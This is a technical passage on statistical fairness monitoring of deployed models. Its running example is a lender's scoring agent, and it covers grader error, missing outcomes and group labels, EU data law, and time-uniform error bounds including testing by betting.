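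The FairMon version has 13 lines and three output streams. The first stream stores each defendant's score and group for two years, the second computes the share of reoffenders in each group who were rated high-risk, and the third subtracts the lowest share from the highest. A trigger fires if the difference exceeds 0.1.

Short rules are easier to check, but they can still be wrong. The FairMon paper describes a one-line rule as comparing true positive rates, but the code conditions on people who did not reoffend, so it compares false positive rates.

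The 2025 team monitored both halves of equalized odds on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. The monitor gave no verdict for two years because no defendant could be classed as not having reoffended until then. It then took less than a month to detect that false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers consider the wait minor compared with the time such tools stay in use, but it mattered for the people whom COMPAS assessed in the meantime.

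The FairMon paper also applies its method to the Google Play Store's moderation reports for December 2025. The groups are languages, and the score is the daily probability that a decision was automated, given the language. The paper suggests that the differences it found between languages may reflect a shortage of moderators fluent in some of them. Automation of German decisions peaked at weekends, which would fit German-speaking moderators working Monday to Friday, but the reports contain no staffing data to confirm this.

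The Google Play formula resembles demographic parity, but it's harder to interpret. An approved loan is better for the applicant than a refusal, whereas an automated moderation decision may be better or worse for the user than a human one. An investigator would also need to know how often automated and human decisions were wrong before calling the difference unfair.

Fetching the data can take longer than the calculation. In a test with Instagram's reports to the same EU database, one day's 5.5 million records took nearly two hours to download. Requesting only the 380,000 or so relevant records reduced this to eight minutes.

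The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues return an interval with a stated confidence, while FairMon's operators return a single estimate. The earlier language of Albarghouthi and co-workers can also express individual fairness, but Henzinger and colleagues obtained much narrower intervals for most of the properties they compared. RTLola's main advantage is that it can express time limits, such as "within two years of the assessment". In the 2025 tests, it was also faster than two databases, one of which needed more than 100 seconds for 500 applicants. This speed matters for a large platform, but a lender making a few hundred decisions a day could run a database query every night.

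### Scoring free text

The lender's agent also writes letters and answers applicants' questions, and these outputs contain no yes or no to count. A second model, the *grader*, must first turn each output into a label or a number. For example, it might return 1 if an answer correctly explains how to appeal and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor can then apply the same formulas to the grades.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a grader that scores answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a score is meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same grader. OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of live ChatGPT traffic and found signs of political bias in less than 0.01% of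 responses.

How far to trust such a figure depends on the grader's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good answers that the grader marks as good, and *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it marks as bad. If the true share of good answers is θ, the grader will on average report

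p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The formula also works for counting biased answers, and it shows why very low measured rates are unreliable. Even if no answer were biased, a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would report a rate of 0.01%.

When the grader has the same error rates for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. If the grader correctly grades 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, J is 0.8, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.

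Errors that differ between groups are worse, because they can produce a measured gap where none exists. Suppose 80% of the agent's answers are good in both groups. The grader marks 90% of the good answers given to A as good, but only 80% of those given to B. In both groups, it marks 90% of bad answers as bad. The measured share of good answers will then be 74% for A and 66% for B.

The lender can correct for this if people label a sample of the answers, which gives estimates of q₁ and q₀. Solving the formula for θ gives

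θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

If the lender uses each group's own error rates, the correction returns 80% for both. If it measures the error rates only on answers to A and uses them for everyone, the correction returns 80% and 70%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data when comparing two language models, which uses the same arithmetic as comparing two groups. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. After a shared correction, it appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections gave a wide interval, from −64 to +53 points, because the grader did little better than chance on one model's answers. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, got the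 direction right but put the gap at about 15 points.

Lee and colleagues show that a shared correction is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is good. To check this condition, the lender needs human labels from both groups. In one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide. If each group's interval were about ±5 points, the gap between the groups would be uncertain by about ±7 points, so a gap of 8 points would be barely distinguishable from zero.

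A grader's errors probably differ between groups. Eloundou and colleagues found that their grader agreed closely with human raters on gender stereotypes but less closely on racial ones. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as graders in 25 languages. Consistency across languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, and it was particularly poor for languages with little training data. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Many evaluations would miss these differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that checked their grader only on all languages together, or not at all.

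Spelling and punctuation can also affect a grader's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 model-written texts, and asked four graders whether each text favoured one of two people. The changes were up to 120 times more likely to turn a neutral verdict into a biased one than the reverse. With a realistic amount of all three kinds of noise, Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 2.1%. The noise was artificial, and the experiment did not establish which verdicts were correct. The result is still a concern for a lender whose grader reads applicants' own messages, if one group tends to write less formally.

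A score can also change because someone replaced the grader. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had graders choose the better of two answers. On one difficult test set, accuracy ranged from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 90% for the best grader, GLM-5.1. Even a strong grader, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Taking a majority of five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy by only two points, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

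The lender should therefore store the grader's version with every grade. When it adopts a new grader, it should regrade a sample of old answers with the new version, so that it can separate a change in the grader from a change in the agent.

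## Scoring when outcomes or group membership are missing

The outcome label and the group attribute are the fields most often missing from a live trace. The lender can't compute equal opportunity or equalized odds without outcomes, and it can't compute any group score without the group attribute. For the earlier values of equal opportunity and equalized odds (0 and 4 points), we assumed that the lender knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

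### Late labels and labels that never come

Some outcomes are missing only because they have not happened yet. While an approved applicant's loan is still running, for example, the lender does not yet know whether it will be repaid. Other outcomes can never be observed because the decision prevented them. If the lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

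Late labels are misleading while they are still coming in, because defaults show up before repayments. A borrower can default in month three but can't finish repaying a two-year loan until month 24. After six months, every loan with a known outcome may be a default. The lender should therefore group loans by age and score a group only after all of its loans have reached the end of their terms, much as the COMPAS monitor waited until day 730 for each defendant.

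Selective labels set a limit that waiting doesn't remove. Take another 1,000 applications, of which the model again approved 480 of 800 from A and 104 of 200 from B. Two years later, 432 of the approved applicants from A and 94 of those from B have repaid. If *r* of a group's refused applicants would also have repaid, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approved is

t = repaid / (repaid + *r*).

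In A, *r* can range from 0 to 320, so *t* lies between 432/752 = 57.4% and 100%. In B, *r* can range from 0 to 96, so *t* lies between 94/190 = 49.5% and 100%. The equal opportunity difference (A minus B) can therefore be anywhere from −42.6 to +50.5 points, so the trace is consistent with severe bias against either group. Even a million applications in the same proportions would give the same range.

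The lender knows the repayment rates among approved applicants, which are almost equal at 90.0% in A and 90.4% in B. Comparing these rates doesn't test equal opportunity, because it leaves out the creditworthy people whom the model refused, and equal opportunity is meant to protect them.

### What narrows the range

The easiest remedy is to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. It seems safe to assume that refused applicants would repay no more often than approved ones, but this only narrows the range to −40 to +48 points. If the lender assumes that 20% to 50% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the range narrows to −10 to +21 points. If it also assumes that this share is the same in both groups, the range narrows to +4 to +7 points.

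The result depends mostly on that last assumption, which is also the hardest to defend. A model that is harsher on B will refuse more applicants from B who would have repaid, which raises the share of repayers among those it refuses. Making the assumption would therefore hide part of the bias the lender wants to measure.

The lender could replace the assumption with evidence by approving a random tenth of the applicants whom the model refuses, about 32 from A and 10 from B. If half of those approved in each group repay, about 160 of the applicants the model refused in A and 48 of those it refused in B were creditworthy. The model's own approval rate for creditworthy applicants is then 73% in A and 66% in B, a gap of 7 points. The margin of error on this gap is roughly ±15 points because there are so few random approvals, and most of it comes from the ten applicants in B.

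Sampling more of the refused applicants from group B would reduce the error fastest, but it would mean treating applicants differently because of their group, which may be unlawful. The experiment would also harm about 21 people, who would default on loans they would otherwise have been refused. The lender could restrict the experiment to applicants just below the threshold, who default less often, but the result would then apply only to that range of scores.

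Data that arrives later can narrow the range without an experiment. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. Suppose 100 of A's refused applicants found another loan and 70 repaid it, while 20 of B's found one and 12 repaid it. The range narrows to between −29 and +34 points. This assumes that each applicant would have had the same outcome on the loan the lender refused, but a smaller or cheaper loan is easier to repay. Underwriters' overrides also produce outcomes for applicants the model refused, but these applicants are not a typical sample if the underwriter approved them for their good pay slips.

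### Watching other signals while outcomes are pending

A *proxy* is something the lender can measure now that tends to change when the model's performance changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) sorts proxies into seven kinds, which the table applies to the lender.

| Proxy | What the lender would watch | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | The share of applicants in each band of scores | Worse performance comes with different scores |
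| Input features | Incomes, credit scores, blank fields | Harmful changes appear in the inputs |
| Model confidence | How many scores are close to the threshold | Scores still match real repayment rates |
| A second model | How often the two models disagree | They don't make the same mistakes |
| Operations | Complaints, overrides, manual reviews | Staffing and policy have not changed |
| Early outcomes | Defaults in the first year | The usual share of defaults still comes early |
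| Stand-in labels | A missed payment within 90 days | The stand-in predicts default equally well in both groups |

Early outcomes are the closest substitute for final outcomes. If 60% of defaults in past years came within 12 months, a lender that sees 29 early defaults in A and 6 in B can estimate totals of about 48 and 10. If borrowers in B tend to default sooner than borrowers in A, using 60% for both groups will make B look worse than it is, so the lender needs a separate figure for each group.

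Financial firms most often monitor score distributions with the *population stability index*. It adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the score bands, and by convention a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Solozobov points out that such limits have no theoretical basis and no known error rate. They can also be far too lax for monitoring fairness. If B's approval rate fell from 52% to 42%, an index computed on two bands, above and below the threshold, would be only 0.04.

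### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

A model that returns probabilities also gives an estimate of its own mistakes, provided it is *calibrated*. This means, for example, that 80% of the applicants who receive a score of 0.8 do repay. The expected number of creditworthy people in any set of applicants is then the sum of their scores *s*. Confidence-based performance estimation, a method associated with the open-source tool NannyML, builds on this. For equal opportunity, the estimate in each group is

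t ≈ (sum of *s* over approved applicants) / (sum of *s* over all applicants).

Suppose that in both groups the approved applicants have an average score of 0.90 and the refused ones 0.40. The estimate is 432 / (432 + 128) = 77.1% for A and 93.6 / (93.6 + 38.4) = 70.9% for B. The lender can compute this gap of about 6 points on the day of the decisions.

Now suppose the model underrates people from B, and 55% of B's refused applicants would have repaid instead of 40%. The true figure for B is then 63.9% and the true gap is 13 points, but the estimated gap is still 6. The lender can check calibration among approved applicants once their loans have finished, but not among refused applicants, for whom the estimate depends entirely on the scores.

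Solozobov warns that calibration also deteriorates when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes over time, and that the estimates then usually make the model look better than it is.

Solozobov also ran an experiment on three of the seven proxies: score distribution, input features and model confidence. The data were 590,540 online purchases over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple fraud model, trained on the first 30 days, stayed fixed through five further periods of 30 days. Solozobov then introduced three kinds of artificial change, each growing stronger from one period to the next:

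- Random noise in three input features. The proxies detected it in 5 of 5 periods.
- Weaker noise, with 3% to 30% of the outcome labels flipped. The proxies detected it in 5 of 5.
- Fraud relabelled as legitimate, with the inputs untouched, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The proxies detected it in 0 of 5.

The experiment combined the proxies with the age and completeness of the labels into a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the available evidence. In the last period of the third scenario, this score was 0.294 with or without the artificial change. The same kind of score computed from the true labels was 0.008 with the change and 0.167 without it.

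The result had to be zero, because the proxies are computed only from the inputs and the model's outputs, and the relabelling changed neither. The lender faces the same limit. If a company that employs many people in B is about to close, its employees' applications will still show the same income and years in the job, so no proxy based on those fields will change.

The perfect results depend on a comparison that a live monitor can't make. Solozobov counted a detection when the score fell more than 0.05 below its value in an identical run without the artificial change. The experiment also covered only one dataset and a weak model. In a related simulation without any change in the data, the score fell below 0.5, the minimum for adequate evidence, after about 32 days. That number depends on a rate of ageing that Solozobov chose, so it's no guide to how often a lender should check real outcomes.

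### Finding out who belongs to which group

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons why group data are missing. EU law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion. Under US credit rules, lenders are generally expected to be fair without collecting an applicant's race, religion or sex. Some people decline to answer because they fear discrimination.

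In a *voluntary survey*, the lender asks applicants directly which group they belong to, but people who were refused may be less willing to reply. If half of the approved applicants answer but only a fifth of the refused ones do, the survey puts the approval rates at 79% for A and 73% for B, when the true rates are 60% and 52%. The lender knows how many people it refused, so it can correct this by giving each refused respondent a weight of 5 and each approved one a weight of 2.

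The correction fails if the response rate also depends on the group. If only a tenth of B's refused applicants reply, the weighted approval rates are about 65% for B and 57% for A, which reverses the gap. Asking everyone before the decision, and stating clearly that their answer won't affect it, avoids the difference in response rates between approved and refused applicants, though some people will still decline to answer.

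A *trusted third party*, such as a university or a statistics office, can hold the group attribute so that the lender never sees it. The lender sends coded identifiers and decisions, and receives only totals for each group. The totals need to cover large batches, because if the third party updated them after every application, the lender could tell each applicant's group from which total went up.

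The remaining option is to infer the group from a name and address. Suppose 60% of the people with an applicant's surname belong to B, and people from A are three times as likely as people from B to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are (0.6 / 0.4) × (1/3) = 0.5, or a probability of about 33%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

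The lender can assign this applicant to A, the more likely group, or count the applicant as 0.67 of a person in A and 0.33 of a person in B. Counting fractions keeps the uncertainty about group membership, but the scores will contain errors with either method.

### How wrong group labels distort a gap

Suppose 90% of the people labelled A and 80% of those labelled B are labelled correctly, and that within each true group, the errors have nothing to do with the decisions. With true approval rates of 60% and 52%, the measured rates are

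- labelled A: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 52 = 59.2%
- labelled B: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 60 = 53.6%

The true gap of 8 points appears as 5.6 points because the labels shrink any gap by the same factor, 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A lender that knows the two accuracies can divide 5.6 by 0.7 to recover the 8 points.

Errors in group labels that are related to the model's decisions can make the measured difference between groups larger or smaller than the true one, or even reverse it. At those accuracies, about 86 people from B are labelled A in the lender's 1,000 applications, and 29 people from A are labelled B. In the table, these numbers and the true rates stay fixed, and only the number of mislabelled people the model approved changes.

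| Mislabelled people approved | Rate for label A | Rate for label B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share as the rest of their group | 59.2% | 53.6% | 5.6 |
| 34 of the 86 from B, 20 of the 29 from A | 57.6% | 62.9% | −5.3 |
| 60 of the 86 from B, 12 of the 29 from A | 61.6% | 39.2% | 22.4 |

The second row could occur if the mislabelled people from B were mostly newcomers to districts where A predominates and had low scores because of their short credit histories. The third could occur if they were mostly well-off residents of the same districts. Since addresses reflect wealth as well as ethnicity, a lender should expect some relationship between mislabelling and scores. Dividing by 0.7 would make both errors worse. To find out which case applies, the lender has to check the labels against reliable group data for a sample that includes both approved and refused applicants.

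### Group data that arrive late

The group attribute can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. For 73% of the patients, race reached the database after the first opportunity to record it, and for over half, the delay was at least 60 days.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group among 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. They did this first with the race data available when the quarter ended, which covered 59% of the patients, and then again as more race data arrived. The health data stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the late race data.

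The early rates for racial groups were wrong by 2.15 percentage points on average, and most were too low, because patients whose race data arrived late tended to be older and less healthy. For Hispanic patients, the early rate for a common diabetes test was 5.6 points too low. The early estimates of gaps between groups were more accurate than the rates, because errors in the same direction partly cancelled out. The average error in the gaps ranged from 0.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the health measure.

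Smaller populations had larger errors. For single practices, 13% of the rates were wrong by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. A lender that publishes scores by branch should expect the same pattern.

Gosciak and colleagues also tried filling in missing race and ethnicity with probabilities inferred from first name, surname and address. This significantly improved estimates of the disparities between groups for only three of the six measures. The method identified Hispanic patients much better than American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and it often overestimated the rates for minority groups.

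The study excludes roughly 11% of patients because usable race data never arrived for them, so it can't show how much permanently missing race data matters. It also concerns health measures rather than a model's decisions, but its method is easy to adapt. A lender that records when it learned each applicant's group can recompute old scores and see how far off its early figures tend to be.

When a fairness calculation gives a different result with missing data, some of the difference is ordinary variation. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels from several methods for making a model fairer. In 37% of comparisons, the audit then recommended a different method. But two audits with complete labels, run with different random seeds and samples, disagreed 54% of the time. A lender should therefore rerun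 its calculation on resampled records before blaming a changed result on missing data. Tomar used the complete labels to compute the fairness scores, so the experiment doesn't show how missing labels affect the scores themselves.

### What European law allows

EU data protection law, the GDPR, treats sex and age as ordinary personal data. It gives stronger protection to *special categories*, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation (listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). An organisation may process such data only if an exception applies. A lender therefore needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, but not to compare men with women.

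The AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, the GDPR's other rules still apply, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

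- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
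- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The newly covered organisations must also be targeting a bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article gives them a permission but does not require them to look for bias. A lender that buys its model is one of these organisations, while a lender that develops its own high-risk model is a provider.

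According to the regulation's recitals, the permission should apply from the act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk requirements begin. The "strictly necessary" test was at issue during the negotiations. The EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping it in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes it.

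A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for the European Parliament to settle its position. The Council and Parliament must then agree on a text.

Inferring ethnicity from a name probably doesn't avoid these rules, because a guess attached to a named person is still data about that person's ethnic origin. Two of the six conditions also cause practical difficulty. One of them, the ban on access by other parties, may stop a lender from sending ethnicity data to a third party for analysis. Having the third party collect the data itself and return only totals fits the wording better, but that party then needs its own legal basis.

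The deletion rule complicates monitoring that runs indefinitely. The lender needs each applicant's group until the outcome is known, so it must set a retention period that long and record the reason. After deleting the individual attributes, it can keep totals for each group and decision if they are large enough to be anonymous, but it can no longer correct a wrong group label or add a late outcome to the right group.

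## Error bounds for a score that is read continuously

In the trace with the 8-point gap, the model approved 480 of 800 applicants from group A (60%) and 104 of 200 from group B (52%). The gap is exact for those 1,000 decisions. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor of past outcomes needs only a running average and makes no error. The underlying approval rates, which the model would show over an endless supply of similar applicants, are uncertain. Even if they were equal, chance could produce an 8-point gap in 1,000 decisions.

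An error bound limits how far the observed gap is likely to be from the underlying gap. Most of the bounds below assume the underlying rates stay constant while the monitor runs. Rates that drift need other methods, and no monitor can bound the long-run gap of a model that might change in any way at any time.

### An interval for a single reading

Suppose the *n* applicants from one group all have the same chance of approval, independently of each other. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the observed rate misses the true rate by ε or more to 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of an interval around the observed rate:

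ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

For 95% confidence in the gap, the lender can split the 5% error equally between the groups. With δ = 0.025, ln(2/δ) is 4.38, and the half-widths are

- group A: √(4.38 / 1,600) = 5.2 points
- group B: √(4.38 / 400) = 10.5 points

If both intervals contain the true values, the estimated gap is off by at most the sum of their half-widths. The gap is then 8 ± 15.7 points, or −7.7 to 23.7, so the trace doesn't rule out equal treatment or even a small bias against A.

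Half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of records. If the observed gap stayed at 8 points, the lender would need about 3,850 decisions in the same proportions (1,000 × (15.7 / 8)²) before the interval excluded zero. A gap of 4 points would take four times as many. Extra records from A help little, because two thirds of the width comes from B.

This interval is conservative. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference, without splitting the error, gives ±10.7 points. The textbook formula, which treats the error as normally distributed, gives ±7.7, so its interval just excludes zero. That formula is reasonable for groups of this size but unreliable when a group has very few approvals or refusals, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of records. The lender should choose the formula before seeing the data, because the choice determines whether 8 points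 counts as evidence of a gap.

### Why repeated reading breaks the bound

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it is computed. If the lender tests a fresh batch of decisions every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 months is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured the effect in a simulation of a credit-risk model. An analyst computed a new 95% interval from each month's data for 36 months. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of the runs, close to 0.95³⁶, which is about 16%.

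When the lender rereads a growing total instead, the readings overlap and false alarms build up more slowly, but they never stop. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for a fair coin and a Hoeffding interval recomputed after every toss. After *t* tosses, the interval's width is proportional to √(ln(2/δ) / *t*), while the largest swings of the running average are proportional to √(ln ln *t* / *t*). The swings shrink more slowly than the interval, so the interval eventually misses the true value, and the probability that it is right at every toss is zero. At δ = 0.05, this argument applies only after more than 10¹⁷ tosses. In practice, false alarms occur long before then because each toss adds another chance of error.

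The two kinds of guarantee differ in where "for every *t*" stands:

- *Pointwise bound*: for every *t*, the probability that the interval at time *t* is right is at least 1 − δ.
- *Time-uniform bound*: the probability that the interval is right for every *t* is at least 1 − δ.

A time-uniform bound allows the lender to read the score after every decision and stop whenever it likes, because the 5% chance of error covers the whole history. A pointwise bound covers only one reading, at a time the lender fixed in advance.

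A lender that reads the score on a fixed schedule can use a simpler method. For 36 monthly readings, it can divide each group's allowed error probability by 36, which gives a bound of ±21.2 points at 1,000 decisions. The guarantee would not cover an unscheduled reading or a 37th month.

### Bounds that hold at every reading

The simplest time-uniform bound divides the error among all the records that might ever arrive. The *n*-th record in a group gets the share δ / *n*(*n* + 1). These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1/*n*(*n* + 1) equals 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The half-width becomes

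ε = √(ln(2*n*(*n* + 1) / δ) / 2*n*)

For the lender this is 10.5 points for A and 19.4 for B, so the gap is 8 ± 29.9.

The shares must not shrink too fast. If the lender halved the share with each new record, the shares would still add up to δ, but a group's half-width would never fall below 59 points.

Giving every record its own share is wasteful because the approval rate after 800 records is nearly the same as after 801. *Stitching*, which Henzinger and colleagues take from Howard and co-workers, divides the trace into blocks of growing length, such as records 101 to 200, 201 to 400 and 401 to 800. It gives each block one share and bounds the largest error in the block. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the interval is much narrower on long traces. Stitching doesn't help on the lender's trace, where the paper's formula gives ±31.6 points. Its interval becomes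 narrower than the simple bound's only after about 1,350 records in a group.

A *mixture* bound works better at this size. Let *S* be a group's approvals minus the number expected at the true rate. For any number λ fixed in advance, the quantity exp(λ*S* − λ²*n*/8) has an expected value of at most 1 after any number of records, so it rarely becomes large. One λ gives a tight bound for only one value of *n*. Averaging over many values of λ, weighted by a bell curve, gives a good bound over a wide range:

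ε = √((*n* + *k*) ln((*n* + *k*) / *k*δ²)) / 2*n*

The lender must fix the constant *k* before it starts. The bound works best when *n* is about ten times *k*. With *k* = 40, the half-widths are 5.8 points for A and 11.7 for B.

| Bound | Half-width after 1,000 decisions | Decisions until a steady 8-point gap excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, for one reading | 15.7 points | 3,850 |
| Error divided among all records | 29.9 points | 19,000 |
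| Stitched | 31.6 points | 17,000 |
| Mixture, *k* = 40 | 17.6 points | 5,000 |

To read the score at any moment, the lender needs about 30% more decisions with a mixture bound, but about five times as many with the simplest bound.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that hold at all times together. In Xu's simulations, the intervals from a mixture sequence were 27% to 34% narrower after 240 monthly readings than those from a sequence that divides the error by *n*(*n* + 1). Mixture sequences need a continuous range of values to average over. When Xu averaged over only 29 values in another test, with the true value between two of them, the interval stopped narrowing at a width of about 0.05. The continuous version reached 0.002 on the same amount of data.

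### Testing by betting

A lender may need only an alarm, not an interval. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to get an alarm that is valid at every reading. The monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the monitor takes one new decision from A and one from B. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. The monitor then multiplies the wealth by

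1 + λ(*D*_A − *D*_B),

where *D* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. At λ = 0.16, the wealth grows by 16% if the model approved only the applicant from A and shrinks by 16% if it approved only the one from B. If the two decisions are the same, the wealth doesn't change.

If the underlying rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, and no choice of stake gives the gambler an advantage. At rates of 60% and 52%, the gambler wins 28.8% of rounds and loses 20.8%. The gambler's wealth then grows by about 0.65% per round in the long run and is typically around 3.7 after 200 rounds.

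The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the model is fair and the gambler plans to stop when the wealth reaches 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, since wealth can't be negative. But in a fair game the average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts. This result is *Ville's inequality*. It also underlies the mixture bound, where the weighted average is the wealth of a gambler who spreads money over many stakes.

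At the lender's rates and with the best stake, the wealth takes about 460 rounds to reach 20. Only one applicant in five comes from B, so this takes about 2,300 decisions. A real monitor takes longer because the best stake is unknown. At λ = 0.5, the gambler would lose 2.7% per round and go broke despite the real gap. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each round with a standard learning rule that keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the expected wait is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) ln(1/Δ²α), where Δ is the true gap, so halving the gap makes this bound a little more than four times as large.

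Very few models have a gap of exactly zero, and with enough records this test will eventually detect even a harmless gap. The lender can instead set a tolerated gap, say 5 points, and run two games, each with half of the allowed false-alarm probability α. One game uses the multiplier 1 + λ(*D*_A − *D*_B − 0.05), and the other swaps A and B. Each game starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if either reaches 2/α, or 40. The paper allows negative stakes here, but a builder should exclude them, because a gambler with a negative stake could profit from a gap below the tolerance. The wait now depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. With a true gap of 8 points the excess is only 3, and the threshold is also higher, so even with the best stake the wait is about 4,000 rounds, nearly nine times as long as with no tolerance.

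An auditor who has to stop before the wealth reaches 20 can draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1, once only, and raise the alarm if the wealth is at least *U*/α. With a wealth of 3.7, the chance of an alarm would be about 18%. This step is mathematically valid, but few lenders would want to explain to a regulator that the verdict depended on a random draw.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit-default, census and insurance data. One conventional method tested each new batch at the same level and raised far more false alarms than that level allows. It raised an alarm sooner than betting in only a few cases, and in those its false-alarm rate was over 50%. The other conventional method halved the permitted error with each batch, which made it slower than betting. The betting method can also use records sampled at known, unequal rates, but it then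 takes longer to raise an alarm.

### A credit-risk monitor that uses bets

Xu's paper applies the same alarm rule to models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early, usually by refinancing. It monitors prediction quality, not fairness. When interest rates fall, early repayments rise for every kind of borrower, so a monitor that counted them would raise an alarm at every wave of refinancing. Xu's monitor instead takes each month's number of early repayments as given and bets only on which loans were repaid early.

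The score is the *calibration slope*. If the model gives one loan twice the odds of early repayment of another, a slope of 1 means the real odds are also twice as high, and a slope of 0.5 means they are about 1.4 times as high. Xu measured the slope on data from 2001 to 2003, subtracted a tolerance, and set the lowest acceptable slope at 0.646. Each month, the monitor calculates how probable the observed set of loans would be at several lower slopes, divides each probability by the one at 0.646, and multiplies its wealth by the average of these ratios. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

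Xu ran the monitor on 1.3 million US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with 20,000 loans in each monthly check. From 2004 to 2015, it raised an alarm for one of six model versions, in May 2007. From 2016 to August 2025, it raised no alarm for either of two versions, one retrained every January and one frozen in 2015. The frozen model's slope over that period was about 0.76, still above the limit. A companion monitor of the overall level of repayments raised alarms in all eight runs. In seven of them, a bank following Xu's scheme would have adjusted the predicted level without a full review of the model.

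The evidence is weaker than it seems, because Xu chose this version of the monitor as the main one after seeing the results. The registered version restarts the bets every month and adds them up. Xu had predicted that it would raise an alarm for frozen models but not for the retrained one. The prediction held in the first period but failed in the second, when the frozen model set off no alarm.

The registered version also has a threshold of 20, but its guarantee is much weaker: an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. In simulations at the lowest acceptable slope, it raised a false alarm within 144 months in 49% to 58% of runs. A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor's threshold guarantees.

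A fairness monitor could also treat the month's total number of approvals as fixed. The lender approved 584 of its 1,000 applicants. If group made no difference, about 117 of those approvals would have gone to B, but only 104 did. Becoming more lenient with everyone would not affect a bet on B's count, given the total.

### When one decision depends on the last

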